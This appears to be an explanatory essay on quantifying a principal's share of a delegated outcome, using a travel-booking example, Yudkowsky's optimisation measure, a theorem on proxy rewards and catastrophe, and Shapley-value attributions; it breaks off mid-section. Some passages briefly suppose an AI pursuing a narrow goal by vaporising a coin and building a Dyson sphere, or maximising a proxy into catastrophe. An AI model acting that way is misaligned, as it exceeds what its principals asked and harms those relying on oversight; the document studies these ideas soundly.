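# How measures of delegation depend on the choice of outcomes and reference distribution

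## Principals, agents and what an instruction leaves open

To delegate is to hand a task to another party. The principal is the person or body that gives the instruction, and the agent is the person or machine that carries it out and decides whatever it leaves open. Much of the literature on delegation concerns what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which the agent has its own motives and may withhold information or act against the principal's intentions. But instructions rarely fix everything, so even a perfectly loyal agent has to decide part of the result. How large is that part, and does the question have a definite answer?

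A traveller tells a booking agent "Lisbon" and lets it choose the week. The agent books Lisbon in week 3. Both decided part of the outcome, and the traveller's part may seem like most of it, or perhaps half. Expressing that share as a number requires defining a few terms.

### The Lisbon example

To measure how much an instruction settled, we first need an outcome space, which is the set of results we treat as possible. Suppose the agent can book a trip to any of eight cities in any of eight weeks. Each booking also has a flight, a seat and a hotel room, and we could never finish listing every such detail. We therefore group results using a partition, which divides the outcome space into non-overlapping cells, and we count results in the same cell as the same outcome. Partitioning by city and week gives 8 × 8 = 64 outcomes, which form a grid with a row for each city and a column for each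 week. Two trips to Lisbon in week 3 with different seats fall in the same cell. To tell them apart, we could split every cell by seat, and the finer partition would be a refinement of the old one.

The outcomes also need weights, and the reference distribution (or base measure) is the set of weights they have before anyone takes the instruction into account. In the example, each of the 64 outcomes has a weight of 1/64. Equal weights are a convenience, since real travellers choose some cities and weeks more often than others.

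An instruction's acceptable set contains every outcome that would satisfy it. For "Lisbon", the set is one row of the grid, with 8 of the 64 outcomes and an eighth of the total weight. It includes Lisbon in week 7, which the traveller would have accepted, but not Athens in week 3. The agent picks one outcome from the row.

The bit is the usual unit for measuring how far an instruction narrows the possibilities. A one-bit instruction leaves half of the reference weight, and each further bit halves what remains. A traveller who says only "in the first four weeks" cuts 64 outcomes to 32, which is one bit. Saying "Lisbon" instead cuts the 64 to 8, which is three halvings, or three bits. Bits measure the reduction in weight, which matches the reduction in the number of outcomes when all outcomes have equal weight.

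Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the word "bit" into the literature in 1948. He credited it to John Tukey, who had shortened "binary digit" in a Bell Labs memo the year before, according to History of Information's *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"*. In computing, "bit" also means a stored binary digit, and the number of digits needed to store an instruction can differ greatly from the number of bits of information it conveys. The typed word "Lisbon" takes up 48 binary digits, at eight per letter. A long, friendly message that asks the agent to choose any city and any week takes up thousands, but it conveys zero bits as an instruction because all 64 outcomes would satisfy it.

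The example is simpler than most real bookings because the traveller speaks once and never checks the agent's choice before the agent pays. In a September 2026 survey by Skift Research and McKinsey, covered in the Tribune's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning*, 74% of travellers preferred to finalise bookings themselves, and 52% wanted to be able to review and change the details before confirmation. But in a Mastercard survey of more than 15,000 consumers, described in Case's *Travellers hand wallets to AI*, one traveller in three would let an AI agent spend up to $1,000 without approving each purchase. An approval step works like a second instruction, since it can rule out outcomes that the first one allowed. The principal's contribution is clear in the example because it is a single word with no later approval.

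### Why anyone wants a number

Part of the interest comes from arguments about how to keep very capable AI under human control. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several kinds of possible AI, including genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate without waiting for commands, perhaps in pursuit of very distant goals. An entry on the online forum LessWrong develops the genie into a "task-based" AI, which follows orders of limited scope that it can fulfil with a bounded amount of effort, and which can question its users before it starts. The hope is that such a machine would be easier to make safe than a sovereign. Such orders also fit the vocabulary above. "Lisbon" has an acceptable set, and the job is over once the agent has booked any trip in it, whereas "the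 best holiday you can possibly arrange" gives the agent no clear point at which to stop.

Although a person who issues commands one at a time seems to stay in charge, Bostrom sees only a fine line between genies and sovereigns, according to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for a reading group on his book. He argues that a good genie should obey the intention behind a command, not just its wording, so it needs a good model of what the person wants. Once the model is good enough to predict the next command, waiting for the person to give it gains little. He also argues that a sovereign could have the single goal of doing whatever the person would have told a genie to do, and would then behave like a genie.

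The travel agent example illustrates the same point more simply. A genie given the command "book me a holiday" chooses the city and the week, and so decides everything on the grid before it waits for the next command. A sovereign that runs the traveller's holidays for life under a mandate that includes "Lisbon, week 3, every year" never waits for a command, yet it decides nothing on the grid. The labels "genie" and "sovereign" therefore distinguish machines by whether they pause between commands, not by how much of the result came from the person, which is surely a large part of what worries people about control.

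Asking for approval does not resolve this either. A genie or a sovereign could show a preview of what it was about to do, but Grace doubted that this would help much in the hard cases. The machine cannot describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it has to summarise, and the person can object only to what the summary mentions. If the flight includes a six-hour stop in Madrid, a traveller who approves "Lisbon, week 3, €600" has approved the stop without knowing it. The traveller may have decided on Madrid in the sense that matters for blame, but did not choose it over an alternative.

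Grace suggested that at least two dimensions underlie Bostrom's kinds: how far the machine acts on a set of preferences, and how much continuing say humans have in what it does, which she called oversight. She thought that the two were broadly substitutes, since the more someone directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. Both dimensions are matters of degree, but she did not offer a scale for either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, does not offer one either. It distinguishes requests with fine-grained objectives from requests with coarse ones, and requests that grant full autonomy from more prescriptive ones, but it does not quantify either contrast. Its notion of delegation is also wider than the one in the Lisbon example, since it includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, which no count of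 outcomes could capture. For example, a traveller can hand over the choice of week entirely and still have to answer to the family for a bad one.

Bostrom was writing about machines that did not yet exist. People now routinely delegate tasks to AI agents, though much more at work than at home. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. People also delegate tasks that have nothing to do with programming. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the reporter uses agents to fill out expense reports, sort email and make hair appointments.

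### Ends and means

An older way to divide up a decision doesn't require numbers. The principal settles the end, meaning what the result is for, and leaves the agent to find the means. On this view, the traveller who says "Lisbon" has kept the decision that matters, even if the agent chooses the airline and booking site. Leaving the means open is the point of delegating, because a principal who spelled out every step would save very little by having someone else carry them out.

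Ends and means are hard to separate because the means also affect the result. Travelling in week 3 is a means of getting to Lisbon, but the week is also part of the outcome, since the holiday may be hotter or more expensive than it would have been in week 6. Lisbon may itself be a means. If the traveller mainly wanted a few days by the sea, Lisbon was one way to get them, and Athens might have served as well. Whether a choice counts as an end or a means therefore depends on which goal one starts from.

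If nobody can cleanly separate decisions about ends from decisions about means, one can instead ask how much of the total result the instruction fixed. The answer would be a matter of degree, and the question would apply equally to genies, sovereigns and human travel agents. However, this measure would not give ends the special standing they had under the old distinction.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes fairly close to such a count for one kind of work. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. The model sorted them into planning (the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished) and execution (such as the code and the commands that Claude runs), and attributed each one to the person or to Claude.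 On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

These figures give a rough picture of who decides ends and who decides means, but they are shares of a list of decisions that a classifier produced. An unweighted share counts each listed decision once, so the choice of a database counts as much as the choice of a programming language. A classifier instructed to include smaller decisions would produce a longer list, which might not divide in the same proportion.

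Counting the agent's actions instead would not show who decided what, because activity rises both when the agent takes over the planning and when the person directs it well. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, which fits Grace's idea of substitutes. But Claude also took about 12 actions on average after a prompt from an expert, compared with about five after a prompt from a novice, and the classifier identified experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions.

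Measuring delegation in bits seems simpler because it requires no list of decisions, only outcomes, weights and an instruction. There is no standard way to do this, but one could build on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimisation power by how small a target a process hits. The measure would divide the bits that the principal fixed by all the bits in the result. This is easy to calculate for the Lisbon booking, and the answer will look exact.

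The traveller said only one word, so someone else had to draw the grid, choosing eight weeks and equal weights and deciding not to count seats. Another person could use a different grid for the same word and the same booking and get a different number. Does the number then describe the delegation, or only the way someone chose to describe it?

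## Measuring an instruction by the outcomes it rules out

The simplest number to attach to an instruction is the weight of its acceptable set, which is 1/8 for "Lisbon". The specification bits of an instruction are minus the base-2 logarithm of that weight:

$$\text{specification bits} = -\log_2 P(A)$$

Here A is the acceptable set and P(A) is its reference weight. "Lisbon" gets three bits, as before. "Lisbon, week 3" leaves a single trip and gets six bits, the most possible on this grid for an instruction that at least one trip satisfies. "Lisbon, week 9" has zero weight because the grid stops at week 8, so its bits would be infinite. The measure therefore makes sense only for instructions that some outcome satisfies.

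The logarithm makes the scores of separate conditions add up when the conditions vary independently, as the city and the week do on the grid. "Lisbon, in the first four weeks" leaves 4 of the 64 trips, which is four bits: three for the city and one for the weeks. Scores do not add in this way when conditions overlap. "Anywhere but Athens" leaves 56 trips and scores about 0.19 bits on its own, but it adds nothing to "Lisbon", which already rules out Athens. Prohibitions tend to score low because they usually remove only a small part of the space. "Anywhere but Athens" would get the same score even if the traveller cared more about avoiding Athens than about anything else in the trip.

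### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation

Yudkowsky devised this kind of calculation for a different purpose. In *Optimization* (2008), he wanted to quantify the power of "a mind or mindlike process", which for him included natural selection. He argued that such processes all hit small targets in large spaces. For example, a Toyota Corolla has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any arrangement of them would make a vehicle, let alone one that drivers would like as much as a Corolla.

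To apply his measure, we take the outcome that occurred and add up the weight of every outcome the optimiser ranks at least as high. We divide this by the weight of the whole space and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Suppose there are eight outcomes of equal weight. An optimiser that achieves its second favourite scores two bits, because two of the eight outcomes rank at least that high, and one that achieves its favourite scores three. A fraction of one in a million gives about 20 bits.

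The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes, both of which Yudkowsky named in *Measuring Optimization Power*, published later in 2008. For a finite space, the measure could come from counting the outcomes, which gives them equal weights. Yudkowsky interpreted the weights as the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimising, so the score reflects how surprising the result would be in that case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) writes this into the definition by using a default distribution, which describes what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Two bits then mean that a result at least this good had a one-in-four chance by default. It is often unclear what the default should be. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and saw the measure as an ideal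 that practical methods could approximate.

Yudkowsky's target depends on what happened, since the better the result, the fewer outcomes are at least as good. When we apply the measure to an instruction, we replace the target with the acceptable set, which depends only on what the principal said. "Lisbon" therefore still has three specification bits if the agent books Athens by mistake.

The two measures agree when the agent cares only about satisfying the instruction and succeeds. Such an agent ranks all eight Lisbon trips equally at the top and the other 56 equally at the bottom. If it books any trip to Lisbon, eight trips rank at least as high, and Yudkowsky's measure gives three bits. If it books Athens, all 64 rank at least as high, and the measure gives zero. So when the agent succeeds, the traveller's three bits of specification and the agent's three bits of optimisation describe the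 same narrowing from 64 trips to eight, and adding them would count it twice.

Sorting trips into acceptable and unacceptable loses a lot of detail. The traveller may much prefer Lisbon in week 3 to Lisbon in week 7, but this doesn't affect the specification bits. Yudkowsky's measure keeps the order of preference but not the distances between outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that achieving the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Weighting outcomes by how much better they are than the worst one might fix this. But then adding a bad enough imaginary disaster to the list, even with zero probability, would reduce the score almost to zero.

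Other instructions have no clear acceptable set. If the traveller asks for "the best holiday you can possibly arrange", Yudkowsky's measure can score the result afterwards, provided that someone knows how the traveller ranks the trips. Specification bits require a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable trips, which the wording does not settle. The request has six bits if only the traveller's favourite trip will do, and two if anything in the top quarter will.

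### Length, information and narrowing

"Bits of specification" can refer to the length of the message in binary digits, the information it gives the agent about the principal's preferences, or how much it narrows the outcomes. Specification bits measure the last of these.

"Lisbon" is 48 binary digits long and narrows the outcomes by three bits. The information it gives depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If the agent thought the traveller equally likely to want any of the eight cities, the word gives three bits. If the traveller goes to Lisbon nearly every year, and the agent already put the chance at 15 in 16, it gives only about 0.09 bits. The narrowing is three bits in both cases because it depends only on the acceptable set and the grid.

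Sets of acceptable trips that are the same size can take different amounts of information to specify. Information and narrowing match in the first case partly because the acceptable trips form a row with a name. Suppose instead that the traveller would accept eight trips scattered across the grid without any pattern, including Lisbon in week 3 and Athens in week 5. The set still has weight 1/8, so the narrowing is still three bits. But there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight trips from 64, and if all are equally likely, it takes about 32 bits to tell the agent exactly which trips are acceptable.

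Two cases in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* show a much larger gap between these quantities. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby imagined a task of outputting ten million binary digits in which neighbouring digits never differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. If every string has equal weight, the narrowing is 9,999,999 bits. But the instruction "Make every digit the same" is 200 bits long at eight bits per character, so it can give the agent at most about 200 bits of information about what the principal wants.

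A 200-digit instruction can narrow the outcomes by ten million digits because the principal and the agent share a language in which this tiny target happens to have a short name. Most targets of the same size have no short name. If the two acceptable strings were chosen at random, describing them would usually take nearly 20 million digits, even though the narrowing would be exactly the same.

Toby's own concern was difficulty. He compared repeating a digit with outputting ten million digits that would play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify as a pleasant song, so the song gets fewer bits, but most people would say it is much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that repeating a digit looks easy because a person immediately thinks of a short program that does it. Someone who tried strings at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would find the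 repeated digit harder to produce than the song.

I think this is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that bits do not measure how much work a task takes. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two mathematical tasks. The first is to find the number that gives a required total when added to another, which takes a single subtraction. The second is to find values that make a logical formula true, for which computer scientists had no fast general method at the time. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, they get the same number of bits. So an instruction with many specification bits may still leave the agent with a lot of work.

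The other case from the comments is an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next flip. That goal amounts to slightly less than one bit, presumably because the coin might also land on its edge or never be flipped. But the AI might vaporise the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless investigation into whether the coin was really gone.

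The commenter meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's measure, since one bit seems a poor description of an AI that does all that. But one bit seems about right as a description of the instruction. The principal ruled out only heads, so the acceptable set includes worlds with and without a Dyson sphere. The number doesn't measure how much the principal might care about that difference. Yudkowsky gave a one-bit example with even higher stakes, in which the position of a single switch determines whether the world survives.

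The coin instruction also gives the AI no information about whether the principal would mind losing the Sun. Conveying everything the principal would mind could take a great many bits.

### How much a designer has to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum for this kind of information in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their principal is a designer whose preferences form a true reward function, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. This function is too complex to write down, so the agent works from an approximation called a proxy reward function. The proxy might come from hand-written rules or a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent learns how its environment works, then adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it, which is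 what "consequentialist" means in the title.

They use mutual information to measure how much the designer has conveyed. This is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the proxy is random noise, its mutual information with the true reward function is zero. If there are four equally likely reward functions and the proxy always identifies the right one, the mutual information is two bits.

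Mutual information also limits how short the designer's message can be. A fixed-length message needs at least as many binary digits as there are bits of mutual information. A variable-length message may be slightly shorter on average, by at most about 13 digits when the mutual information is a couple of thousand bits. The message includes everything through which the proxy comes to reflect the designer's wishes. When someone types a short prompt into a model trained on a large collection of human judgements, those judgements are part of the message too.

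The agent may also be unable to produce a given outcome, however good it is. Expected attainability is the probability that the agent would bring about an outcome if it tried as hard as it could, averaged over the environments it might face. The traveller with eight scattered trips needs to send a longer list when the trips are less attainable. If every trip were available, the traveller could name just one. If each trip had only a one-in-four chance of being available, the agent would go through about four names on average before it found one it could book, so the traveller would need to list several.

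Their Theorem 1 combines these ideas using three numbers:

- The baseline b is the expected true reward if the agent pursued an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, plus half a standard deviation. An example would be a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained neural network. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so Marklund and colleagues expect b to be close to zero.
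- The safety threshold v is the expected true reward below which they call the result catastrophic. It lies somewhere between b and what the designer could expect from an agent that acted without any knowledge, such as an untrained robot that falls over and stays there.
- The attainability p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome.

If the agent's expected true reward is at least v, and two assumptions about the designer's preferences hold, then

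$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward function r* and the proxy r̂. The expression in brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose v is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is 1 in 1,000. The first term in the brackets is about 2.82 and the second about −0.49, for a total of 2.33 bits. Multiplying by 1,000 shows that the mutual information must be at least about 2,300 bits.

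A toy case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being good, with a reward of 1, and otherwise has a reward of 0. (The baseline can then be the plain average, 0.01, because the proof uses the average of the positive rewards and adds half a standard deviation only as a convenient upper limit.) No outcome can occur more than once in 1,000 environments on average, so the probability must be spread over at least 1,000 outcomes. At best, these are the top 1,000 in the proxy's ranking. Half of them must be good to reach an expected reward of 0.5, but only about ten would be good if the ranking were random. Raising the chance that one entry is good from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information. Because the entries are independent, 1,000 of them take 1,000 times as much.

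With equal weights, the good outcomes in this case make up about 1% of the space, so "bring about a good outcome" has only 6.6 specification bits. Yet the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits of information about which outcomes are good. As with the scattered trips, a fairly large set of outcomes can require a long description.

The result is much more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline. Reducing b to 0.001 raises the bracketed term only from 2.33 to 3.98 bits, but reducing p to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the whole minimum by ten. A minimum of 2,300 bits is small, equivalent to about 290 typed characters. The theorem becomes worrying only with far more extreme numbers. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as the whole future course of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need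 millions or billions of them. These are rough guesses, and the researchers did not measure attainability for any real system.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the prior, meaning the probabilities of the designer's possible preferences before any message. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so all outcomes look alike at first, and learning that one is good gives no information about the rest. Knowing that the traveller loved Lisbon in week 3 would not help an agent predict whether they would like it in week 4. Real preferences have patterns, and "Lisbon" works as an instruction because it refers to one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a reward.

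The other assumption is that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. This also seems doubtful for people, who often form their wishes around the options they have. For example, a travel agent can learn something about what its customers want just from seeing which routes the airlines still fly.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum. A proxy could carry far more than 2,300 bits and still lead to disaster, for instance if most of them concerned outcomes the agent could never reach. The theorem also applies to an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective without restraint. But Marklund and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information there is some proxy with which a suitably constrained agent does better than one acting without any knowledge.

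Letting the designer give feedback along the way should also help, because the designer no longer has to plan for every contingency. If the agent finds that only three trips are still available, it can ask which one the traveller prefers, and the answer conveys at most about 1.6 bits.

Information about preferences is therefore a poor basis for calculating the principal's share of a result, because it can change with what the agent already knew even if the instruction and the booking stay the same. Message length is no better, since adding polite phrases could double it. Specification bits avoid both problems. They also come from the same grid as the booking, so we can compare the row the traveller chose with the single cell the agent booked.

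## From bits to a share

Three specification bits could be nearly all of a result or a small part of it, depending on how much there was to settle. To turn them into a share, we have to divide by a total. The obvious candidate is the total bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the reference weight of the cell that occurred. Lisbon in week 3 has a weight of 1/64, so its total is six bits.

Let c be the cell that the agent booked. If c lies in the acceptable set A, its weight P(c) equals P(A) times P(c | A), where P(c | A) is the fraction of the acceptable set's weight that c holds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

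$$\underbrace{-\log_2 P(c)}_{\text{total bits}}=\underbrace{-\log_2 P(A)}_{\text{specification bits}}+\underbrace{\left(-\log_2 P(c\mid A)\right)}_{\text{bits the agent adds}}$$

Of the six bits in the Lisbon booking, three came from the traveller and three from the agent, who chose one week out of eight. The share fixed is the traveller's specification bits divided by the total bits, so here it is 3/6, or one half. If the traveller had said only "in the first four weeks", that would have fixed a sixth of the same booking, and "Lisbon, week 3" would have fixed all of it.

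Counting the trips each party removed gives a different answer that depends on who chose first. "Lisbon" removed 56 trips and the agent's choice of week removed the other seven, so the traveller's share is eight-ninths. If the agent had picked the week first, the agent would have removed 56 trips and the traveller seven. Shares measured in bits don't depend on the order, because each choice cuts the remaining trips to an eighth.

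The split also holds only if the agent follows the instruction. If it books Athens instead, P(c | A) is zero and the last term is infinite. Dividing three by six still gives one half, even though the agent ignored the instruction.

### Relatives of the ratio

The numerator of this ratio adapts Yudkowsky's count, and the denominator is the self-information, or surprisal, of an outcome.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose the closest published measure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They take the surprisal of a text under a language model with no prompt, and subtract the surprisal of the same text given the person's prompt. The human contribution is this difference divided by the surprisal without the prompt. If an agent would book any of the 64 trips with equal probability, and any Lisbon week with equal probability after hearing "Lisbon", the traveller's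 contribution is one half on this measure too.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. The models either polished a full text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject, and the scores fell in that order. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of cases, and their choice of which had more human contribution matched the measure about 96% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The agreement supports the ranking of fairly clear cases, but it doesn't show that a text with a score of 0.6 is 60% human.

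There is also an averaged version, which describes a whole practice of delegation instead of one booking. It divides the mutual information between instruction and outcome by the entropy of the outcome, which is the outcome's average surprisal:

$$U=\frac{I(M;Z)}{H(Z)}$$

Here M is the instruction and Z is the outcome. U, which statisticians call the uncertainty coefficient, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that knowing the instruction removes on average. If the traveller is equally likely to name any of the eight cities and the agent picks the week at random, U is 3/6, as before.

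Unlike the single-booking share, U requires a distribution over instructions. Suppose the traveller says "Lisbon" 15 times in 16 and divides the remaining chance evenly among the other seven cities. The city then has only about 0.51 bits of entropy while the week still has three, so U drops to about 15%, even if the word and the booking in week 3 are the same as before.

U also depends on how the agent responds. If each city has one cheapest week and the agent always books it, anyone who knows the city can predict the week. U is then 1, although the traveller had no say over the week. The single-booking share stays at one half because it depends on the reference weights of the 64 trips and not on how predictable the agent is.

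### Who comes first

Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes and their weights, the number of bits credited to the traveller can depend on the order of counting. Suppose the agent's habits favour two of the eight cities, Lisbon and Porto, so strongly that it would have booked one of them without being told. The traveller says "Lisbon". If we count the traveller's instruction first, it narrows eight cities to one, which is three bits, and the habits add nothing. If we count the habits first, they narrow eight cities to two, which is two bits, and the instruction adds one bit.

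Every city still has a reference weight of 1/8 in both calculations. Using the agent's habits as the reference distribution would change these weights. When the agent's three bits for the week are included, the traveller's share of the trip is either 1/2 or 1/6.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) met the same ambiguity in biology in *The Information Theory of Individuality*. They wanted to know how much of an organism's next state comes from the organism and how much from its environment. The total information that the two together give about the next state can be divided in two ways. One can credit the organism with everything its present state predicts and the environment with the remainder, or credit the environment first and give the organism the remainder. They based different notions of individuality on the two splits.

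A common solution is to average over the orders. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation, does this by crediting each party with the average amount it adds when it joins. The traveller adds three bits in one order and one in the other, so the traveller gets two bits and the agent's habit gets one. The traveller's share of the whole trip is then a third.

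The average is justified by a uniqueness result. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms. In the usual formulation, the parts must add up to the whole, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's value in two combined games is the sum of its values in each. Symmetry, the fourth axiom, requires equal credit for parties that make equal contributions in every combination.

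In the Lisbon case, the split depends on the symmetry axiom. One bit, the choice of Lisbon over Porto, comes only from the traveller. Either party alone could have supplied the other two bits, so the axiom divides them equally, which gives the traveller two bits in total. An equal division makes sense for two people with equal claims to a sum of money. It is less convincing as an account of who settled the city, because the traveller gave an order and the agent merely had a habit, and that difference doesn't affect the split. Also, no actual order of events gives the traveller two bits.

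The average also depends on how many parties we count. If two people at the agency have the same habit and we list them separately, the two overlapping bits are split three ways and the traveller's total falls from 2 bits to about 1.67, even though the traveller's word and the booking are unchanged. Without symmetry, we could put any weight w on the order with the traveller first, and the traveller would get 1 + 2w bits, anywhere from 1 to 3.

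### Do instructions come first?

One might reply that the principal should go first, and so get all three bits, because an instruction comes before the action that carries it out.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) formalizes this idea to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Its method drops symmetry and averages only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) gives the example of two identical variables, one a causal ancestor of the other. Ordinary Shapley values would split the credit equally, but one might want to give it all to the ancestor. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) acknowledges that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, and cites evidence that people tend to credit or blame the root cause first.

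But if we count strictly in order of time, the habit comes first, because it came before the instruction, which came before the booking. The traveller then gets only one bit.

Causal order depends on the history. If the agent's brochure showed only Lisbon and Porto, the habit helped cause the instruction, and the traveller again gets one bit. If the agent acquired the habit from this traveller's earlier trips, there is a good case for putting the traveller first, which gives the traveller three. If neither influenced the other, there is no causal order, so the asymmetric method returns to equal weights and gives the traveller two. The reply therefore replaces a choice of order with a question about where the agent's habits came from. That question may be hard to answer for a human travel agent and harder still for a model trained on millions of people's writing.

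The method is also fragile because, as *Causal Shapley Values* notes, adding causal links with zero strength can change asymmetric values. Suppose someone draws an arrow from the traveller to the agent's habit and then estimates that it has no effect. The arrow still fixes the order, so the traveller's bits rise from two to three although nothing about the trip has changed.

A causal order also doesn't determine which end of the chain should get the overlap. *Asymmetric Shapley values* also describes a version that puts immediate causes first, which favours whoever acted last. A principal who wants credit for the plan and an agent who wants credit for the execution could each pick the version that suits them. I think the reply works best where the agent had no leanings of its own, but then there was no overlap to divide.

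### When neither choice means anything alone

In the Lisbon and Porto case, the two contributions overlap. Contributions can also interact, so that each has an effect only in combination with the other. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and provisionally reserves Lisbon or Porto. The traveller, who doesn't know which, is equally likely to say "keep it" or "switch".

The final city is the exclusive-or of two bits, the message and the reservation, so it depends only on whether they match. The message "switch" alone leaves Lisbon and Porto equally likely, as does the reservation alone, but together they determine the city. The message and the reservation therefore each have zero mutual information with the city, while the pair has one bit.

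Here, the party we count first gets nothing and the other gets the whole bit. Counting in order of time therefore gives the traveller the whole bit if the agent tosses the coin before the traveller speaks, but nothing if the traveller says "whatever comes up, switch" before the toss. Shapley averaging gives each party half a bit in both cases.

Published measures differ here because they count the human at different points. The uncertainty coefficient counts the human first and gives the traveller 0%. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which applies its measure to weapon systems that a human operator supervises, counts the human last. Its measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about the system's action that remains once everything the automation did is known. This gives the traveller 100%, or full responsibility in ResQu's terms,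 but the same formula also gives the agent 100%. The two "shares" therefore add up to 200% under ResQu and 0% under the uncertainty coefficient.

The coin puzzle also arises in practice. Someone working on a draft with an agent often says "shorter", "the other one" or "undo that", and these instructions determine the result only together with what the agent has already done.

Geneticists have had the same argument about dividing a trait between genes and environment. Richard Lewontin objected to such attempts in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). When two bricklayers build a wall together, we can measure their contributions by counting each one's bricks. But when one worker only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show how much of the wall each of them built. He concluded that when causes interact,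 we can't quantify how much each contributed to an individual event.

The usual alternative is to ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes. Lewontin argued that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. He imagined two genotypes, one that does better in the cold and one that does better in the heat, with equal averages over the full range of temperatures. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance would show a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction, which misrepresents how the trait works. Real organisms can behave like this. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, with a line for each genotype, and many of the lines crossed.

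The switch example has the same weakness. If the agent's coin lands on Lisbon nine times in ten, "keep it" usually leads to Lisbon and "switch" usually leads to Porto. The message now carries about 0.53 bits about the final city, so the traveller's share when the traveller is counted first rises from zero to 53%, even though the rule that combines message and reservation has not changed.

Lewontin allowed that an analysis of variance can recover how each cause works, but only when effects add, meaning that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. Effects add in the original Lisbon booking, because "Lisbon" cuts the grid to an eighth whichever week the agent picks. Even so, the averaged share depends on how much each party's choices vary, as in the example of the traveller who nearly always says "Lisbon".

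The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, begins with a case where such a question makes sense, which is whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then combine the two. A similar calculation works for "Lisbon", because we can find its three bits without knowing the week. It fails for "switch", because we can't calculate the word's effect on the city without knowing the reservation.

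### Giving overlap and interaction their own entries

Two shares may not be enough. Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, each source has its own unique information (U₁ and U₂), and synergistic information (S) is available only from both together. Krakauer and colleagues thought a decomposition of this kind would resolve their ambiguity.

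If M₁ is the traveller's message, M₂ is whatever the agent brings and Z is the result, the parts must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(M_1;Z)&=R+U_1\\ I(M_2;Z)&=R+U_2\\ I(M_1,M_2;Z)&=R+U_1+U_2+S \end{aligned}$$

In the switch example, the first two lines equal zero and the third equals one bit. If no part can be negative, that whole bit must be synergy. For the overlap case, suppose the traveller is equally likely to name any of the eight cities, and the agent's habit always narrows them to a pair that includes the named city. The three lines are then three, two and three bits, so two bits are redundant and one is unique to the traveller. Both descriptions seem right.

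The examples work because they are extreme. In general, three equations can't determine four unknowns, so redundancy needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer's own definition gives one bit of redundant information for the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent bits and the target is the pair. This is odd because neither source reveals anything about the other.

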